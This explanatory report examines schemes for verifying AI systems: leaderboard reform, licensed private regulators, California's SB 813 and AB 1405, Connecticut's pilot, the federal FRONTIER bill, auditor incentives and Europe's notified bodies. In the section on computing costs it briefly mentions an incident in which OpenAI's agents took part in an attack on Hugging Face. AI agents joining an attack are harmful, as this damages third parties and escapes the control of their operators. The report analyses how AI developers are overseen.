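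Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The limit would do little by itself, because a developer could test three versions at a time, nine times in a row, and still choose the best of 27. Publishing every score would let readers see all 27 results and discount the highest. The researchers also want Arena to remove open and closed models at equal rates, list every removal, and show models more often when their scores are still uncertain.

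None of these changes requires a second leaderboard, but they depend on outsiders being able to check whether Arena follows its rules. Singh and colleagues could check this because Arena had published the results of many contests and anyone can use the site and record which models appear. Nobody outside the government can run a similar check on the model evaluations that CAISSI no longer publishes.

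## Competing private verifiers of AI systems

Instead of relying on one testing centre, a government can license several private checkers and let AI developers choose among them. American legislators began writing this into law in 2026, calling the checkers independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Europe has used a similar system for medical devices since the 1990s. In both cases the government decides who may check, but the company being checked usually picks and pays the checker, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

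### Buying oversight from a licensed regulator

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), first published as a draft in 2019, sets out the fullest version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire such a regulator.

Supporters of competing private verifiers want to solve two problems. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to turn broad aims into workable rules for AI, so governments have left much of the detail to industry standards bodies, which have the skill but do not answer to voters. For example, an ISO technical report offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, although in other areas of life judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination.

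Under a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars. To get a licence, private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, must show that their methods achieve that outcome. Every developer must then sign up with a licensed regulator. One regulator might use machine learning to look for risky driving in the cars' data, while another writes rules and carries out inspections. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

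Hadfield and Clark want developers to be able to switch regulators easily. They expect regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since each must achieve the required outcome to keep its licence. If that worked, competition would produce better methods without lowering standards.

Whether competition among private regulators works depends on how well the government can measure the outcome. Suppose the limit for driverless cars is two serious accidents per million miles. A fleet that drives ten million miles a year should have no more than about 20, so a lax regulator whose client has 40 will stand out within a year. Now suppose the outcome is whether anyone uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. A strict regulator keeps the yearly chance of this at 0.1% per model, and a lax one lets it rise to 1%. If each oversees five models for ten years, the chance that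 nothing happens is 95% under the strict regulator and 60% under the lax one, so the government would probably see two clean records.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their main example. They propose that an expert group license companies that do red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The group would judge whether a company's methods justify "high confidence" that the model is not vulnerable. This is a sensible way to handle a rare disaster, but it requires the government to judge methods rather than results. Private regulators were proposed partly because technical expertise is scarce, and the government would still need much of that expertise to judge their methods. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical experts.

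They expect these markets to be international. In one example, seven private regulators check that facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one uses jury-like panels of people. One country accepts all seven, another rejects the panels, and a third rejects the three that inspect only training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries. Private regulators would therefore have a commercial reason to be strict, because a licence that more governments accept is worth more to their clients. S&P gained customers in insurance ratings in a similar way.

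A government would also have fewer organisations to watch, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and the regulators could expose one another's cheating. But Hadfield and Clark warn that the model cannot make up for a lack of political will. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the financial crisis, and Boeing's 737 MAX, whose fatal crashes followed repeated official warnings that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate.

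### A market with very few buyers

Competition may also fail because there are too few developers. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators, and only about five companies now develop frontier models. Even with all five as clients, a verifier that served only frontier developers would get at least 20% of its revenue from the largest, twice the 10% limit on revenue from one client that American credit rating agencies face.

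Having few clients also weakens the threat to revoke a licence. Suppose all of a verifier's clients are equally profitable, and one threatens to leave unless the verifier drops a finding. A verifier with n clients keeps n − 1 of them if it refuses. If it gives in, it keeps all n, unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses them all. If q is the chance that the government finds out, honesty pays when

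n − 1 ≥ n(1 − q), or q ≥ 1/n.

The last column of the table adds a fine equal to the profit from four clients.

| Number of clients | Chance of discovery needed to keep the verifier honest | With the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |

A verifier with a single client has nothing to lose by giving in to that client's pressure, because it would lose all its business anyway if it refused. If five verifiers had one frontier developer each, the threat of losing their licences would barely deter them from giving in. If one verifier had all five developers, a 20% chance of being discovered would be enough to deter it, and no developer could threaten to leave because there would be no other verifier. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market to protect competition, but in this example such a limit would make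 verifiers easier to pressure. Clients in other industries would make a verifier harder to pressure, as long as it would lose them too if its licence were revoked.

### How California's bill lost its liability shield

An early version of California's SB 813 would have created a regulatory market in which the state attorney general designated private bodies to certify AI models, for renewable three-year terms, according to the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

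*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay critical of IVOs, describes this shield and says that the bill failed. In fact, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version, without the shield, on 9 September 2026. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a planned state commission and the state's own safety standards. The amendments also made clear that developers did not have to use an IVO.

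The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for ending their designation. A developer may pay its IVO at market rates, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, having been audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

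This differs from Hadfield and Clark's design in that developers do not have to buy oversight and the state does not set the outcomes. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicants are competent and independent. It must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers will be the IVOs' customers.

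The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the direct reward for a pass, as advance payment did for rating agencies, but a developer can still choose an IVO with a reputation for leniency. IVOs must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding. These reports need not include audit results, so a developer could commission an audit and keep unfavorable findings from the public.

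Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The final law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Dropping that ban could matter, because Laffont and Tirole thought that jobs in the industry were a more common means of influence than cash.

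BSA opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. Its support is weak evidence of how strict the laws are, because SB 813 lets developers ignore IVOs altogether.

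### Connecticut's five verifiers

Connecticut will run a pilot with up to five IVOs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant describes the harms it wants to prevent, proposes an acceptable level of risk, and explains how it will measure whether models stay below that level. The state's Department of Consumer Protection then decides which applicants to approve.

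The department could therefore approve two verifiers with different standards for the same risk. Suppose one allows a medical chatbot to give a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and the other once in 10,000. A developer whose chatbot gives one once in 20,000 will go to the second. If a patient later sues, the developer can present its verification as evidence, and the jury may not know that a stricter verifier would have rejected the chatbot. Shoppers faced the same difficulty with rival forest labels, although in court a lawyer can point out the difference.

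The act limits the legal protection that developers get from verification. The protection applies only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not in actions by the attorney general or a state agency, and it covers only the kind of harm that the verifier checked. A developer loses the protection if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction that the verifier required.

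The department's commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the IVO was supposed to prevent and the failure exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. California's list of grounds for revocation includes false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, but not harm from a verified model.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. That is enough time to learn whether companies take part and what verification costs, but probably not enough to learn whether it prevents serious accidents. The act has no rule on who pays the IVOs.

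Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, praised the pilot as the start of a working framework. It also reports that Virginia has ordered a state commission to study the model.

### The bill in Congress

The FRONTIER bill would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. A bipartisan group introduced it in the House in July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would cover companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to assess, among other things, how well it controls catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

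Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. An IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to report any important limits on that access. The IVO would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a test before public release could miss.

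The IVO would report at least every six months and would have to send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This is a strong protection against hiding bad verdicts, because a developer that changed IVOs after a harsh report could not keep that report from the government. A bond issuer or an AI developer on Arena, by contrast, could leave a low score unpublished. The reporting rule would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient IVO at the start.

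The bill defines a model as acceptably safe if the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose one IVO estimates that a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model is acceptable by this simple calculation. If another IVO puts the chance at 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Both IVOs could be honest, but a developer would have good reason to find out in advance which one makes lower estimates.

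A separate yearly audit would apply to a wider group of companies, those that had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same period. The auditor would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough. SaferAI scores safety frameworks on what companies promise, whether or not they keep those promises, so having both checks would close a gap. The auditor's fee could not depend on its findings, and neither party to the audit could have a financial interest in the other. A developer that broke the bill's reporting and audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

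| | California (SB 813) | Connecticut | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026 | Pilot from October 2027 | In committee |
| Who approves IVOs | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | The largest must |
| Who selects the IVO | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer may, but not according to the result | No rule | Normally the developer |
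| Who defines acceptable risk | No state standard | The IVO, with state approval | The bill, in general terms |
| What the developer gains | An audit is relevant evidence in lawsuits | Evidence in some private lawsuits | It meets a legal duty |
| Who can revoke approval | The same agency | The commissioner | The Under Secretary, who must do so in some cases |

All three schemes let a developer satisfy its obligations, or earn its reward, with one verifier of its choice. They also put a single public office in charge of the verifiers, so a company that wanted lenient verification could try to influence that office instead of five IVOs. Under the federal bill, the office would be in the Commerce Department, which also houses the government's own testing centre.

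Some demand for auditors will come from elsewhere. Illinois passed a law in July that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, six companies agreed in an accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, so a company could comply by hiring either a demanding technical evaluator with full access to its models or a consultancy that reads its policies and interviews a few managers. The deadline is also a year before California must publish its criteria for IVOs and two years before it must open its register.

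### Developers that choose their referees

The AI Frontiers essay considers the developer's power to choose and pay its verifier a key flaw in all these schemes. The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for this view, and its remedies, random assignment and pooled fees, would suit AI verification in some ways. Because there are only a handful of large developers, a public office could easily assign IVOs at random, but each IVO would have to stay with a developer for several years to learn how it trains and protects its models.

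The American schemes rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence. The FRONTIER bill goes furthest, because the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fall short of acceptable safety. An IVO can avoid this only if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems that its client would rather hide. It might also lead an IVO to protect itself by reporting everything. If a report lists 200 possible weaknesses, the IVO can point to whichever one later causes an accident, but the developer and the government will have difficulty finding the three that matter. The threat may also be weaker if there are few IVOs. A government with only two licensed verifiers may hesitate to close one and leave several of the largest AI companies waiting for the other.

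In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warned against the alternative of paying verifiers for the faults they find. They modelled a government that wants good AI audits but cannot tell a good auditor from a bad one. In their model, companies learn to behave safely when their auditor is thorough. A thorough auditor then finds little and earns little, so auditors stop investing in better methods.

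Suppose thorough work costs an auditor 5, and the government pays 20 for each unsafe company it catches. A company that knows its auditor is thorough behaves safely, so the auditor catches nothing and loses 5, while a careless auditor also catches nothing but spends nothing. Bova and colleagues recommend paying auditors for every audit unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The thorough auditor then earns 20 − 5 = 15. The careless auditor's client behaves unsafely, and if the government has a 50% chance of discovering this, the careless auditor earns only 10 on average. The thorough auditor earns more as long as the chance of discovery is above 25%.

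The government therefore still has to re-check some of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The government or a common fund must also pay the auditors, because if the developer pays, a careless auditor may earn more from extra clients than it loses in withheld fees.

The AI Frontiers essay argues that developers should instead have to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk can lose money if the judgement is wrong. For example, a developer with a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm would cost its insurer an average of $10 million a year. A $3 million safeguard that halved the risk would save the insurer $5 million. The insurer could then offer a $4 million discount for installing it, and both would gain. An IVO paid a fixed fee has no such direct stake in the safeguard.

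Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. If an insurer has $5 billion of capital and its client causes $100 billion of harm, the insurer can lose only a twentieth of that, so it has too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Because these disasters are very rare, a careless insurer could also charge low premiums and profit for years, and developers would be free to choose the cheapest insurer. A regulator would have to estimate the risk itself to decide how much capital insurers must hold. American insurance regulators have found such estimates difficult even for mortgage securities.

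### Who pays for the computing

AI verifiers can depend on developers for more than fees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the investigation, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). It also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

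The credits show how expensive an investigation can be, and that a company can help or hinder one without paying a fee, though they do not show that METR softened its findings. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or examine less of the evidence. An evaluator that expects to need credits again next year also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. California's rule that fees must not depend on the result would not remove this pressure, because the company could give the credits unconditionally and then not offer them next time.

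AI models from the same developer tend to make the same errors, so a model used to investigate a related one may overlook the kind of behaviour that it would produce itself. A second investigation with another company's model would be a useful check, but it might double the cost.

The evaluators' staff also have ties to developers. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. The rules in AB 1405 and the FRONTIER bill mainly cover current jobs and financial interests rather than past ones.

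An auditor's access to information matters as much as money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines a frontier audit as one based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Labelling audits by level would make the promises in the White House accord easier to compare, because the public would know if one company's audit had been a short review and another's had continued all year.

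The FRONTIER bill would also make an IVO less dependent on developers' goodwill, because it includes a right to demand staff time and records "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Requiring developers to provide computing credits on the same terms, or to pay for them through a common fund, would reduce that dependence further.

### Europe's notified bodies

The AI Act adopts a system that the European Union has long used to certify products from lifts to heart valves. A national authority designates private organisations as notified bodies. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it, and the certificate is valid throughout the Union.

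Notified bodies will have a limited role in AI, however. The providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess their own compliance. Outside checks apply mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already needed them, including many medical devices. Under the Act, the European Commission's AI Office, rather than notified bodies, supervises the developers of frontier models, and Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

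Medical devices show how the system can fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. Its notified body was the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010.

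The court held that European law at the time required notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, and the case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient to keep a client. But a notified body that did more than the law required would have been more expensive and inconvenient for manufacturers than its rivals. Competition therefore gave notified bodies little reason to make the surprise visits that might have exposed PIP.

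Rules that took effect in 2021 require notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices. These checks are harder to prepare for, but the rules don't change who chooses or pays the notified body.

### Devices approved first in Europe

One case cannot show whether Europe's system lets through more unsafe devices than a single authority would. In the *BMJ*, Hwang and colleagues (2016) compared Europe's system with that of the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the single authority. They followed 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe had approved between 2005 and 2010.

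Of the 232 devices approved first in Europe, 62 (27%) later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 11 of the 77 (14%) approved first in the United States. After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues estimated that alerts and recalls occurred at 2.9 times the rate among those approved first in Europe, with a wide margin of error of 1.4 to 6.2 times.

The result is consistent with the argument that manufacturers exploit being able to choose which checker they pay, but the two systems also applied different standards. For high-risk devices, the FDA generally required evidence that a device was safe and effective, while Europe required evidence that it was safe and performed as the manufacturer intended. A single strict public authority applying the European standard might have approved many of the same devices.

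Manufacturers also chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their least proven devices to Europe because approval was easier there. The European devices would then have been riskier from the start, though that would itself be a result of Europe's lenient system. Of the 232 devices, 103 had not gained American approval. The FDA might have rejected some of these, while the makers of others may never have applied.

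Patients can also lose out under a slower or stricter system. Of the 206 devices that both systems approved, 129 reached Europe first, so Europeans got the useful ones sooner. Europe's tougher rules have since also caused delays. In 2023 the EU gave the makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, partly because the notified bodies could not process all the applications in time.
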